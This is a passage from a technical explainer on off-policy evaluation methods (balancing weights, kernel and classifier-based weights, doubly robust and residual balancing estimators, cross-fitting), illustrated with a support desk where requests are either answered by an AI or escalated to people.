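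Kaul and Kim's intervals don't carry over directly to the desk. The proof assumes that each outcome is an exact linear function of the covariates. They state that standard techniques can extend the proof to noisy outcomes, but they leave out the details. At the desk, one medium-risk escalation in a hundred ended in harm, though all had identical covariates, so no function of the risk band fits the data exactly. The bound $k$ is also usually unknown. And since the method uses recorded outcomes to choose the weights, the analyst can no longer fix the weights before seeing the harms.

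### A benchmark where balancing often failed

To support their case, Kaul and Kim write that entropy balancing and stable balancing weights could not be applied to over 40% of the studies in the comparison by Cousineau and colleagues, because of infeasibility problems involving the tolerance. Both methods did fail on 3,187 of the 7,700 datasets (41%), but these datasets were simulations built on the covariates of the same 4,802 people, not separate studies.

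Cousineau and colleagues also attribute the failures to collinear covariates, meaning covariates that duplicate one another or combinations of one another, which they chose not to remove. This explanation is more convincing. An exact duplicate can't make balance impossible, because it adds a constraint that the weights already satisfy, but it can break the matrix calculations that a solver relies on. The exact version of Imai and Ratkovic's method, which aims at the same kind of balance, returned an estimate for all 7,700 datasets. An analyst whose software fails should therefore look for redundant covariates before loosening the tolerance.

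The accuracy results are a bigger concern. Cousineau and colleagues ran seven optimisation-based methods with default settings, and their typical errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations of the outcome. The seven would have ranked in the worst quarter of an earlier competition that tested 24 other methods on the same datasets. A method that models the outcome with regression trees had an error of 0.018. Cousineau and colleagues suggest that the default settings or the lack of preprocessing may explain the larger errors. Many of the simulated outcome functions were nonlinear, so balancing only the covariate means would have left the kind of error seen at the desk. But kernel balancing, which also balances nonlinear functions of the covariates, still had an error of 0.091. That is about five times the error of the regression trees, which estimate the shape of the outcome function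 from the recorded outcomes.

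## Balancing the log towards a whole policy

At the desk, each action group had to resemble the requests for which the target policy would choose that action. The same rule applies to any number of actions and to policies that choose at random. Each case counts towards an action's target in proportion to the probability that the policy would choose that action for it. If a policy escalated each of the 2,500 medium-risk requests with probability one half, each would count as half a request in the target for escalation and half in the target for AI answers.

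In symbols, give record $i$ a weight $W_i$, on a scale where all $n$ weights add up to $n$. Balance then requires

$$\frac1n\sum_{i:\,A_i=a}W_i\,\phi(X_i)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\pi(a\mid X_j)\,\phi(X_j)$$

for every action $a$ and every function $\phi$ on the analyst's list. The constant function belongs on the list too, because it makes the weights in each action group add up to the number of cases that the policy would send there.

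Many medical studies estimate the average effect of treating everyone rather than no one, so the treated and untreated groups have to match the same population. To evaluate a policy, an analyst has to match each group to its own target population, which changes with the policy. Comparing ten policies therefore requires ten sets of balancing weights but only one propensity model.

An analyst could weight every action group once to match the whole population, and then multiply each weight by the target policy's probability of the logged action. This works if the weights balance everything that matters, but it can fail if they balance only a few covariates. Suppose the desk's analyst uses entropy balancing to make the mean risk score in both groups match that of all 10,000 requests. The multiplication then removes the low-risk escalations, so the remaining ones no longer have the right mix,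 and the estimated harm rate is 1.23% instead of 1.35%. Giving the agreeing escalations their own target recovers the 1.35%.

*Focused Context Balancing for Robust Offline Policy Evaluation* (Zou, Kuang and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches. In a simulation with 5,000 records and 50 covariates, the typical error was 0.94 with a common target and 0.49 when each action group had its own target. The paper's method had the lowest error of the eight methods compared in 23 of 24 simulated settings. But the simulated outcomes were linear or nearly linear in the covariates, which suits a method that balances only covariate averages. The published version also leaves the constant function off its list of functions to balance. With the risk score as the only covariate and a negligible variance penalty, it would estimate the desk's harm rate at 1.09%, because the weights on agreeing records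 would not add up to 3,000 and 7,000 requests.

### Guarding against every smooth outcome function

The analyst still has to choose the list. Kallus replaces the list with a class of smooth functions and looks for the weights that perform best for the worst-case function in that class.

For an action $a$ and a function $f$ of the covariates, the imbalance is

$$B_a(W,f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_{ia}\,f(X_i),\qquad d_{ia}=W_i\mathbf 1[A_i=a]-\pi(a\mid X_i).$$

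The number $d_{ia}$ is negative (a deficit) where the policy would take action $a$ but the weighted log has no record of it, and positive (a surplus) where a record carries more weight than its own case needs. If $m_a$ is the outcome function for action $a$, the error of the weighted average $\frac1n\sum_iW_iY_i$ is $\sum_aB_a(W,m_a)$ plus weighted noise. This extends the earlier error decomposition to several actions.

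A kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two cases, defines the class of functions. An example is $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/s^2)$, which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The bandwidth $s$ sets how fast it falls. Functions in the class are weighted sums of similarities to particular cases $x_l$, $f(x)=\sum_lc_l\,k(x_l,x)$, and their size is $\lVert f\rVert^2=\sum_{l,l'}c_lc_{l'}k(x_l,x_{l'})$. A function that changes sharply between similar cases has a large size, so limiting the size to 1 keeps only the smooth ones.

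The largest imbalance over this infinite class has a closed form:

$$\max_{\lVert f\rVert\le1}B_a(W,f)^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n d_{ia}\,d_{ja}\,k(X_i,X_j).$$

A surplus at one case can cancel a deficit at a similar case, because the sum multiplies their product by a similarity close to 1, but it cancels almost none of a deficit at a very different case.

Minimising this expression alone could pile weight on a few well-placed records, so Kallus adds a variance penalty. In its simplest form the full problem is

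$$\min_{W}\ \sum_a\max_{\lVert f\rVert\le1}B_a(W,f)^2+\frac{\lambda}{n^2}\sum_iW_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W_i\ge0,\ \ \sum_iW_i=n,$$

where $\lambda$ stands for the noise variance relative to the squared size of the outcome functions. Both terms are quadratic in the weights and the constraints are linear. Such a problem is called a quadratic program, and standard solvers find its optimum.

Kallus proves that the expected squared error, given the logged cases and actions, is at most a multiple of the minimised quantity. The multiple depends on the true noise and the true size of the outcome functions. An analyst knows neither, so the bound doesn't provide a confidence interval. In a Bayesian reading, the minimised quantity is exactly the expected squared error if the analyst's prior for each outcome function is a Gaussian process with this kernel and the penalty uses the true noise variances.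 The analyst can then choose the bandwidth and the penalty by finding the values under which the recorded outcomes are most likely, though this makes the weights depend on the outcomes.

The estimate converges to the right answer as the log grows, under conditions on overlap and smoothness. Besides overlap, the theorem requires the inverse-propensity weights to have a finite mean square. The desk meets this condition, with a mean square of 7.96. The theorem constrains these weights, even though the quadratic program never computes them, because balancing can only redistribute weight among existing records. If the log contains almost no cases of some kind, no redistribution can represent them well.

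If the outcome functions meet the smoothness condition, meaning they belong to the kernel's class, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so a log four times as long halves it. If they don't, the error still goes to zero as the log grows, provided the kernel is flexible enough, as the one above is, but the theorem gives no rate.

Computation limits the method to logs of moderate size. The desk's 10,000 records require computing about 50 million pairwise similarities, and a log with millions of records would need a subsample or an approximation.

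### Records that disagree with the target policy

Inverse-propensity weighting gives zero weight to every record whose action a deterministic target policy would not have chosen. Kallus points out that this waste is specific to policy evaluation. When a study compares treating everyone with treating no one, every patient belongs to one of the two groups, so every record contributes to the estimate.

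The quadratic program can use a record whose logged action disagrees with the target policy. Suppose the desk recorded a risk score from 0 to 100 and the target policy escalated every request that scored 30 or more. A logged escalation with a score of 29 disagrees with the policy, but it shows what happened when a person handled a request almost identical to one scoring 30, which the policy would escalate. If the log has few escalations around 30, the program gives this record weight because the surplus it creates at 29 offsets a deficit at nearby scores.

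This borrowing is valid only if the harm rate after escalation changes little between scores of 29 and 30. It would mislead if a different refund procedure applied from 30 upwards, because the record at 29 would come from the wrong procedure. We can't detect such a jump from the covariates and actions, though we might from the recorded outcomes, but only if there are enough of them on both sides.

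A larger bandwidth lets the program borrow more from less similar records. As an example, we can apply the program with $\lambda=1$ to the escalated group alone in the original three-band log, coding the bands as 0, 1 and 2. With a bandwidth of 1, neighbouring bands have a similarity of 0.37. The 100 low-risk escalations, all of which disagree with the target policy, receive 0.7% of the group's weight, and the desk's overall estimate stays at 1.35%. With a bandwidth of 3, the similarity rises to 0.89 and the low-risk escalations receive 6% of the weight. The estimate rises to 1.41% because the program also shifts weight to the high-risk records to offset the low-risk ones.

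Borrowing could help much more in Kallus's simulation, which had 100 records and five actions. Each case was a point in a plane. The outcome had considerable noise, and lower values were better. For each action, the expected outcome was lowest at one point and rose smoothly with distance from it. The target policy always took the action with the lowest expected outcome, and its true average outcome was 0.852. Kallus kept the cases fixed and redrew the actions and outcomes 1,000 times.

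| Weights | Typical error | Bias | Standard deviation | Records in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity, true propensities | 2.209 | −0.005 | 2.209 | 14 |
| The same, self-normalised | 0.519 | −0.181 | 0.487 | 14 |
| Self-normalised, estimated propensities | 0.463 | −0.251 | 0.390 | 14 |
| Balancing weights | 0.280 | 0.227 | 0.163 | 91 |

The third row shows the best of the eight standard weighted estimators. Balancing had about the same bias but less than half the standard deviation, which is consistent with its using more records. Kallus did not tune the kernel, and the true outcome functions lay outside its class, so the method did not depend on a perfectly chosen class.

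However, bias accounts for about two thirds of the remaining squared error. The balanced estimates averaged about 1.08, while the true value was 0.852. Borrowing is a likely reason. The target policy takes each action where its cost is low, so the disagreeing records for that action mostly come from places where its cost is higher. The same bias could arise when evaluating any policy that chooses its actions well. At a support desk, it would make a good escalation policy look more harmful than it is. These results also come from only one simulated problem with one set of 100 cases, and the problem's smoothly rising costs favour borrowing.

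### Weights from a classifier

Sondhi, Arbour and Dimmery (2020), in *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation in General Action Spaces*, turned the search for weights into ordinary classification, which scales to much larger logs. The analyst writes two rows for each logged case. One contains the case and its logged action, with the label 0. The other contains the same case and the action that the target policy proposes, with the label 1. A classifier learns to estimate the probability $\hat p(a,x)$ that a row with action $a$ and covariates $x$ is a proposed one. Each logged record then receives the odds as its weight:

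$$W_i=\frac{\hat p(A_i,X_i)}{1-\hat p(A_i,X_i)}.$$

This works because the proposed and logged rows cover the same cases and are equal in number. The true odds for an action in a given case are therefore $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$, the inverse-propensity weight. Among the desk's medium-risk requests, escalation appears in 100 logged rows and 2,500 proposed rows, so the odds are 25, the same weight as before. Low-risk escalations appear in 100 logged rows and no proposed ones, so their odds are zero. The analyst needs to know only what the policies did or would do, without writing down a probability for either, which helps when the logging policy was a complicated set of engineers' rules.

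Sondhi and colleagues also prove bounds on the bias and variance of the resulting estimate, which shrink as the classifier's loss approaches its minimum. An analyst can therefore choose the classifier and its settings by cross-validation, without using outcomes. The researchers describe Kallus's method as a special case with a particular loss and a variance penalty.

However, the weights balance the covariates only as well as the classifier's odds approximate the true ones. A decision tree would reproduce the desk's odds exactly, but a logistic regression on the numerical risk score, with a separate intercept and slope for each action, would not. Among the escalated rows, the regression fits a steep slope because no proposed row is low-risk. The 25 high-risk escalations then get 93% of the group's weight instead of 17%, and the estimated harm rate after escalation is 7.5% instead of 2.2%.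 Cross-validation would favour the tree in this example, but the weighted covariate means are still worth checking.

To test the method on discrete actions, Sondhi and colleagues converted public classification datasets into logs. Each item to be labelled was a case, each possible label was an action, and choosing the correct label earned a reward. The target policy was a random forest. Across 100 repetitions on each dataset, the classifier's weights usually gave a lower typical error than inverse-propensity weights from an estimated model, but slightly higher bias.

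The logging policy in these tests chose labels uniformly at random, so every propensity was one divided by the number of labels, and the covariates did not influence the logged action. An analyst who knew this could have used the exact propensities, but the comparison estimated them with boosted trees. The results show that the classifier handles chance variation better than boosted-tree propensity estimates do. They provide little evidence about logs in which an action's cases differ systematically from the rest, which is the usual reason to balance.

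The gains were larger for continuous actions, such as a price or a dose. The target policy was a regression model's prediction, and the reward fell with the prediction's distance from the true value. The classifier's weights usually gave lower error and bias than inverse-propensity weights, and on two datasets the error was less than a third as large. Inverse-propensity weighting needed the probability density of each logged action, which it estimated by assuming a normal distribution around a predicted mean. The classifier doesn't need that assumption. But the logging policy again ignored the covariates.

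For discrete actions, the estimator drops every record whose action differs from the proposed one, so unlike Kallus's method, it doesn't borrow information from records with other actions. For continuous actions, exact matches almost never happen, so the estimator partly counts records whose logged action is close to the proposed one. Borrowing across similar actions in this way requires the outcome to change smoothly with the action.

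### When the system recorded its probabilities

If the system logged its exact propensities, the analyst doesn't need to estimate them with a model that could be wrong. Inverse-propensity weighting is then unbiased whatever the shape of the outcome function, so balancing may not be needed to avoid bias.

Estimates can have large errors even when the probabilities are exact, because the probabilities describe what the system would do on average and a particular log can depart from that average by chance. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues, the propensities were known and uniform, yet many of the estimates from small logs clustered at zero or one. Weights fitted to the log itself can correct for some of this chance variation.

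Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explain why estimated propensities can give a more accurate estimate than the true ones. They compare weights based on the true propensities with weights based on the observed share of each action in each kind of case, assuming a finite number of distinct cases. The estimate from observed shares is algebraically identical to one that predicts every outcome from the recorded averages and then corrects the prediction with weighted errors. Estimating the propensities therefore adds an outcome model without the analyst fitting one, and in large samples this never increases the error. The result holds even if the logging policy ignored the covariates.

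The size of the gain depends on the outcomes. If the desk's code specified exactly the escalation probabilities that the log shows, the standard errors, in percentage points, would be as follows.

| Weights | Outcome is a harm | Outcome is the absence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.387 | 2.61 |
| True probabilities, self-normalised | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| Observed shares | 0.378 | 0.378 |

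The two outcomes contain the same information, but with weights based on the true probabilities, the estimate for the second has almost seven times the standard error. This is because nearly every record has a value of 1 for the second outcome, so chance variation in the sum of the weights becomes error in the estimate. Self-normalisation removes most of this extra error. Using observed shares instead reduces the error only slightly further, because harms are rare and mostly unpredictable within a risk band.

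The best possible large-sample variance has a formula, which Narita derives for logs of this kind:

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid X)^2}{\pi_0(a\mid X)}\,\mathrm{Var}(Y(a)\mid X)+\big(\theta(X)-V(\pi)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\theta(x)$ is the average outcome under the target policy in cases with covariates $x$. Estimated propensities reach this limit if the estimates converge to the truth fast enough, and the true propensities generally do not. In logs from the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent, the narrower intervals changed the conclusion. With estimated propensities, a new policy for choosing ad designs showed a statistically significant improvement of 10–15% in the click rate, and with the true ones it did not.

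Zou and colleagues found larger errors with true propensities than with estimated ones in all 24 of their simulated settings, but this is weaker evidence for using estimated propensities than it looks. They did not self-normalise the estimator that used the true propensities, and the average outcome in the 50-covariate simulations was around 170, so a small chance error in the sum of the weights had a large effect on the estimate. In Kallus's simulation, which included self-normalised versions of both, the errors were 0.519 with true propensities and 0.463 with estimated ones.

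*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2016) supports keeping the recorded probabilities. The efficiency results assume that an analyst can learn how outcomes or propensities depend on the covariates. When few cases match on all their covariates, learning the outcome function requires it to be smooth or to have a known form. Wang and colleagues drop that requirement and prove that, when cases never repeat, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of inverse-propensity weighting with the true propensities by more than a constant factor.

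The theorem concerns the worst case, and the constant in their lower bound is 700, so it does not rule out large practical gains. In their experiments, even an imperfect outcome model usually helped. But the theorem shows that any systematic gain must come from an assumption about outcomes. Zhou and colleagues show that estimation increases bias in small samples, and that it does not reduce variance when a doubly robust estimator already has a correct outcome model.

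Balancing can use records that disagree with the target policy, which self-normalised weights with exact probabilities cannot do. This helps most when there are many actions, few records agree with the target policy and outcomes change smoothly. It helps little at the desk, where the harm rate after escalation jumps from 1% to 8% between neighbouring bands.

A more cautious option is to start with weights based on the recorded probabilities and calibrate them to the log, as survey statisticians do with a sample's original weights. With the 4.5% escalation probability from the earlier example, each of the 100 medium-risk escalations would start with a weight of 22.2. Calibrating to the 2,500 medium-risk requests would raise it to 25. Disagreeing records start with a weight of zero and keep it, so the estimate doesn't use their outcomes.

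The kernel weighted importance sampling of Spear and colleagues makes a similar correction without solving an optimisation problem. In cases with any given covariates, correct inverse-propensity weights average 1. Their estimator divides each record's weight by a local average of the weights of similar cases:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{w_iY_i}{\bar w(X_i)},\qquad \bar w(x)=\frac{\sum_jk_h(x,X_j)\,w_j}{\sum_jk_h(x,X_j)}.$$

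With a very large bandwidth $h$, this is ordinary self-normalisation. If only requests in the same band count as similar, the desk's medium-risk weights of 22.2 have a local average of 0.889, and dividing the weights by that average gives 25 again.

Spear and colleagues tested the estimator on ten datasets. When the propensities were wrong, it had a lower error than ordinary self-normalisation on six of the seven datasets they report for that condition, and about the same error on the seventh. With correct propensities the two were about equal, and with continuous outcomes the new estimator did worse. As the bandwidth shrinks, each weight is divided by itself and the estimate drifts towards the logging policy's result. This bias matters for safety because the estimate will tend to understate the difference if the new policy is more harmful than the old one. The proof of consistency requires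 every weight to be above some positive minimum, which rules out a deterministic target policy like the desk's.

Zhu (2026), in *From Weighting to Modeling*, gives another way to avoid dividing by small probabilities. The method multiplies each outcome by the target policy's probability of the logged action, then fits a smooth curve to these products as a function of the propensity. The estimate for a case is the sum of the curve's values over every available action. Zhu reports much lower variance than with inverse-propensity weighting at similar bias. The fit pools cases with similar propensities, however much their covariates differ. At the desk, the curve would have to climb from 1% at a propensity of 0.04 to 8% at 0.05, and a smooth fit to three recorded harms would probably flatten that rise.

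## Adding a model of the outcome

Most of the estimators so far reweight recorded outcomes. An analyst can also use those outcomes to predict what each action would lead to in each case. The direct method averages the predictions for the actions that the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat m_a(X_i).$$

Here $\hat m_a$ is an outcome model for action $a$, usually a regression that the analyst fits to the records in that action group.

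At the desk, the simplest model predicts the recorded harm rate for each band and action. It gives 70 harms among the low-risk requests, 25 among the medium-risk and 40 among the high-risk, or 1.35%, the same as weighting by observed shares. A simpler model can give a different answer. The straight line fitted earlier to the 225 escalations gives 2.83% for escalated requests and 1.55% overall. (The AI-answered requests keep their recorded 1% throughout this section.)

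*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) explains why this happens. Analysts typically fit the outcome model without reference to the target policy, so it may be accurate where the policy never takes the action and inaccurate where it does. Low-risk requests make up 44% of the escalations used to fit the line, but the target policy would escalate none of them.

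### Correcting the model's errors

The log shows how wrong the model was on the cases it recorded. The doubly robust estimator adds a weighted average of those errors to the direct method:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V_{\text{DM}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nW_i\big(Y_i-\hat m_{A_i}(X_i)\big).$$

The straight line predicts 85 harms among the 3,000 requests that the target policy would escalate. Among the 100 logged medium-risk escalations, it predicts 2.33 harms, but one occurred. Each of those records has a weight of 25, so the correction subtracts 33.3 harms. Among the 25 logged high-risk escalations, it predicts 1.33 harms, but two occurred. Each of those records has a weight of 20, so the correction adds 13.3 harms. The total is 65 harms, or 2.17%, as before.

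A good model can likewise make up for bad weights. The entropy-balancing weights that matched only the mean risk score gave an estimate of 3.21% on their own. If the analyst combines them with a model that predicts each band's recorded rate, the errors within each band sum to zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again 2.17%.

For one action group, with weights $w_i$ that sum to 1 and $N$ target cases, the same estimator can be written as

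$$\sum_iw_iY_i+\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat m(X_j)-\sum_iw_i\hat m(X_i)\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the imbalance in the predictions that remains after weighting. In the earlier decomposition, the bias of a weighted average was the imbalance in the true outcome function $m$. With the outcome model, the bias is the imbalance in the model's error, $m-\hat m$. The weighted noise stays the same.

With inverse-propensity weights, Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is the average, over the target policy's cases and actions, of

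$$\Big(1-\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)}\Big)\big(\hat m_a(x)-m_a(x)\big),$$

where $\hat\pi_0$ is the estimated propensity. The product is zero wherever either factor is zero, and two small errors multiply to a very small one.

But if the weights and the outcome model are both far off, adding the model can make the estimate worse. Suppose the true chance of escalating a medium-risk request is 4%. The earlier weights, based on 4.5%, give 1.32% for the desk, which is 0.03 points too low, and adding the straight line gives 1.39%, which is 0.04 points too high. The line's error for medium-risk requests is 1.33 points, more than their 1% harm rate, so it is less accurate for them than predicting no harm, which is what plain weighting amounts to.

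### Residual balancing

Logs with hundreds of covariates are difficult for both regression and weighting. Exact balance is usually impossible when there are more covariates than records. A lasso regression can still produce predictions, but it shrinks coefficients. As a result, a covariate with a small effect on harm can cause a large bias if its average differs greatly between the logged and target cases.

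Athey, Imbens and Wager (2016), in *Approximate Residual Balancing*, combine the two methods to deal with this. For an action group of $r$ records, the analyst first computes weights by minimising

$$(1-\zeta)\sum_iw_i^2+\zeta\max_k\Big(\sum_iw_i\phi_k(X_i)-\bar\phi_k\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_iw_i=1,\quad 0\le w_i\le r^{-2/3},$$

with $\zeta=0.5$ by default. The analyst then fits a lasso, or the related elastic net, to the outcomes in the group, and adds the weighted errors to its predictions. The regression captures the strong effects, and the weights pick up the many weak ones that it missed.

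To see how the gains combine, suppose the analyst lists the risk score and its square, and uses the earlier weights with a tolerance of 0.1. Suppose also that a penalised regression has shrunk both slopes to half their least-squares values. The recorded rates imply 2.17%.

| Estimate for escalated requests | Bias comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | original imbalance × true coefficients | 1.33% |
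| Regression alone | original imbalance × coefficient errors | 1.75% |
| Weights alone | remaining imbalance × true coefficients | 2.53% |
| Both | remaining imbalance × coefficient errors | 2.35% |

The method requires overlap but no propensity model. However, as Athey and colleagues point out, it relies on linearity twice, once in the regression and once in the weights that correct it. The theory also requires that only a few covariates have nonzero coefficients.

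One test of residual balancing used a Californian welfare-to-work programme that had been randomised separately in four counties, with different treatment probabilities and different kinds of participants. The estimators adjusted for 93 covariates but not for the county, and their results were compared with a benchmark estimate that used the county. Over 1,000 random subsamples, residual balancing had low error and its 95% intervals covered the benchmark about 95% of the time. The doubly robust estimator with a fitted propensity model did poorly, because the propensity model often predicted nearly the same probability for everyone. This is good evidence for balancing directly when propensities are hard to learn, though it comes from a single programme.

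### Learning the weights

Debiased machine learning also uses weighted errors to correct a flexible outcome model. Some versions learn the weights by Riesz regression, even though the log contains no correct weights to use as training labels. *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression* (Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues, 2024) describes this method.

Write $\alpha(a,x)=\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$ for the correct weight and $f(a,x)$ for a candidate. Expanding the squared error gives

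$$\mathbb E\big[(f(A,X)-\alpha(A,X))^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[f(A,X)^2\big]-2\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)f(a,X)\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

The unknown $\alpha$ now appears only in the constant, because correct weights turn an average over logged actions into an average over the target policy's actions. An analyst can compute the other two terms from the log. For a medium-risk escalation with candidate weight $v$, they add up to $0.04v^2-2v$, which is smallest at $v=25$, the inverse-propensity weight.

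If the candidates are linear functions of a fixed list, Riesz regression with a suitable penalty gives the same weights as minimum-variance balancing that allows negative weights.

### When both parts are one regression

Bruns-Smith and colleagues proved that combining a linear outcome model with linear weights gives the same estimate as a single linear regression. We can see why using only the desk's risk score.

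Let $\bar x$ and $\bar Y$ be the mean score and harm rate of the 225 logged escalations. Linear weights have the form $w_i=\frac1{225}+c(x_i-\bar x)$ for some constant $c$. With $S=\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2$, they move the mean score by $\hat d=cS$. The least-squares slope is $b_{\text{ols}}=\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)Y_i/S$, so

$$\sum_iw_iY_i=\bar Y+c\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)Y_i=\bar Y+\hat d\,b_{\text{ols}}.$$

The weighted average is therefore the least-squares line, read off at the weighted mean score. Now let $d$ be the full distance from $\bar x$ to the target mean, and let $b$ be the slope of any other linear outcome model. The correction for the remaining imbalance is $(d-\hat d)\,b$, and the combined estimate is

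$$\bar Y+d\,\big[(1-q)\,b+q\,b_{\text{ols}}\big],\qquad q=\frac{\hat d}{d}.$$

The bracketed term is the slope of a single line, which mixes the model's slope with the least-squares slope. Here $q$ is the share of the required shift that the weights achieved.

At the desk, $d$ is 0.5 and the least-squares slope is 3 points per band. The weights with a tolerance of 0.1 move the mean score by 0.4, so $q$ is 0.8. If a penalised regression has a slope of 1.5, the mixed slope is $0.2\times1.5+0.8\times3=2.7$, and the estimate is $1.33+0.5\times2.7=2.68\%$.

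With several covariates, each coefficient has its own $q$, which can be below 0 or above 1. In the residual-balancing table, the weights overshoot the target for the squared score, and its $q$ is 1.09.

The combined estimate equals the plain least-squares estimate in two situations. The first is when the weights balance the listed functions exactly, because every $q$ is then 1 and the outcome model has no effect. The second is when the outcome model is an unpenalised least-squares regression on the same list, which makes the weights irrelevant. With only the risk score on the list, the estimate is 2.83% in both situations.

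An analyst at the desk could therefore run a regression, compute minimum-variance weights, combine the two in a doubly robust estimator, and get 2.83% from all three. The algebra guarantees this agreement, so it is not evidence that the estimate is right, and 2.83% is 0.67 points too high. Strictly, least squares is itself doubly robust, because it is consistent if either the outcome function or the correct weights are linear in the listed functions. But both conditions depend on the same list, and at the desk both fail because the list omits the squared score.

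Bruns-Smith and colleagues show that the result also holds for nonnegative weights, except that the least-squares coefficients then come from only the records with positive weight. Rotnitzky, Smucler and Robins (2025) proved a more general version for other weights, such as those from entropy balancing, in *A note on the relation between one-step, outcome regression and IPW-type estimators*. In their version, the mixture uses any coefficients for which the weighted errors sum to zero, instead of the least-squares coefficients. Adding a linear outcome model still doesn't change the estimate when balance is exact, so the desk's entropy-balancing estimate stays at 3.21% whatever line the analyst adds. *Balancing Weights for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025) proves that the correction also disappears in problems with several stages, each with its own weights.

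A second safeguard is more useful if it relies on a different assumption. A logistic regression of harm on the same risk score predicts rates of 0.08%, 0.84% and 8.3% for the three bands, which gives 2.09% for the target requests. Correcting that estimate with the entropy-balancing weights gives 2.04%. Both are close to 2.17%, whereas the weights alone gave 3.21%. The close fit is partly luck, because harm in this log rises steeply from band to band, as a logistic curve does when rates are low. The equivalence covers kernel regression and some random forests, but not logistic regression or general neural networks. *Residual Balancing for Non-Linear Outcome Models in High Dimensions* (2025) extends residual balancing to nonlinear outcome models.

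Software can also produce exact balance without the analyst noticing, by setting the penalty on the weights to zero. Bruns-Smith and colleagues compared three ways of setting this penalty in 36 simulated problems, using ridge regression for both the weights and the outcome model. Cross-validating the Riesz loss was worst in 31 problems. It set the penalty to zero in 56% of draws, although zero was never the best value. Cross-validating the imbalance was best in 25 problems, and reusing the outcome model's penalty was best in 10.

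The same collapse occurred in a well-known dataset on a job-training programme. With 11 covariates, cross-validating either the imbalance or the Riesz loss reproduced the least-squares estimate, even though the outcome model was heavily penalised. Reusing the outcome model's penalty for the weights lowered the estimated earnings gain by about $400. Comparing the combined estimate with plain least squares takes a minute and shows whether the collapse has occurred.

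### Cross-fitting and confidence intervals

A flexible model can memorise the outcomes it was trained on. Its errors on those records are then zero, and so is the correction, however badly the model predicts new cases. Cross-fitting avoids this by computing each record's error from a model that never saw that record. *Characterization of parameters with a mixed bias property* (2019) describes a version with two halves. With five parts, the steps are:

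1. Split the log at random into five parts, with each action group spread evenly among them.
2. For each part, fit the outcome models and the weight function on the other four.
3. For each record in the part that was left out, compute
$$\psi_i=\sum_a\pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat m_a(X_i)+\hat W(A_i,X_i)\big(Y_i-\hat m_{A_i}(X_i)\big).$$
4. Average all $n$ values of $\psi_i$ to get the estimate. Divide their standard deviation by $\sqrt n$ to get the standard error, and go 1.96 standard errors either side for a 95% interval.

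The weights have to be a function that the analyst can apply to new records. Entropy balancing provides one, because its fitted coefficients can be used to compute a weight for any covariate values. Those weights won't exactly balance the left-out part of the data, so the correction is no longer automatically zero.

The interval is valid in large samples if the bias is small compared with $1/\sqrt n$. The bias is a product of the errors in the outcome model and the weights, so it is enough for each error to shrink just faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Neither the model nor the weights would be accurate enough alone at that rate. For 10,000 records, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01.

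Residual balancing uses the whole log for both parts, with a simple variance formula for each action group:

$$\hat{\text{Var}}=\sum_iw_i^2\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)^2.$$

With the recorded rates as the model and weights from observed shares, the desk's interval is again 0.6% to 2.1%. This interval covers uncertainty about the 10,000 logged requests. To also cover uncertainty about future traffic, the analyst adds the variance of the predictions across cases, divided by $n$, which is negligible here.

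Dudík and colleagues give a bound that holds for any sample size and needs no normal approximation, though they expect it to be too loose in most settings. For the desk, with known propensities and an accurate model fixed in advance, the bound is 2.2 percentage points in either direction. The interval runs from zero to about 3.5% and includes the logged rate of 2.63%. Neither interval accounts for the error that arises when both the outcome model and the weights omit the same function.

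### When the correction helps

Dudík and colleagues also derive the variance. For a deterministic target policy with correct propensities, it is

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathrm{Var}\big(m(X)\big)+\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\sigma^2(X)}{\pi_0(X)}\Big]+\mathbb E\Big[\frac{1-\pi_0(X)}{\pi_0(X)}\big(\hat m(X)-m(X)\big)^2\Big]\Big),$$

where every quantity refers to the action the target policy would take. The first two terms are the best possible variance given earlier, and only the last depends on the outcome model. Inverse-propensity weighting has the same variance with $\hat m=0$.

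At the desk, the middle term accounts for 95% of that variance, so even a perfect outcome model would lower the standard error only from 0.387 to 0.378 points, the same reduction that observed shares gave. A poor model can raise the standard error. If the analyst used the AI's own harm rates, 4% and 20%, as predictions for escalated requests, it would rise to 0.402, though the estimate would still be unbiased.

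The correction helps more when covariates predict most of the outcome, as they might for handling time. Like self-normalisation, it also helps when outcomes are far from zero.

Dudík and colleagues converted nine classification datasets into logs and compared estimators on them. The direct method had a large bias because its linear model fitted badly. The doubly robust estimator had a lower typical error than inverse-propensity weighting. However, the logging policy chose labels uniformly and the estimators used the exact probabilities, so the experiments tested whether the doubly robust estimator reduces variance, not whether it protects against wrong propensities.

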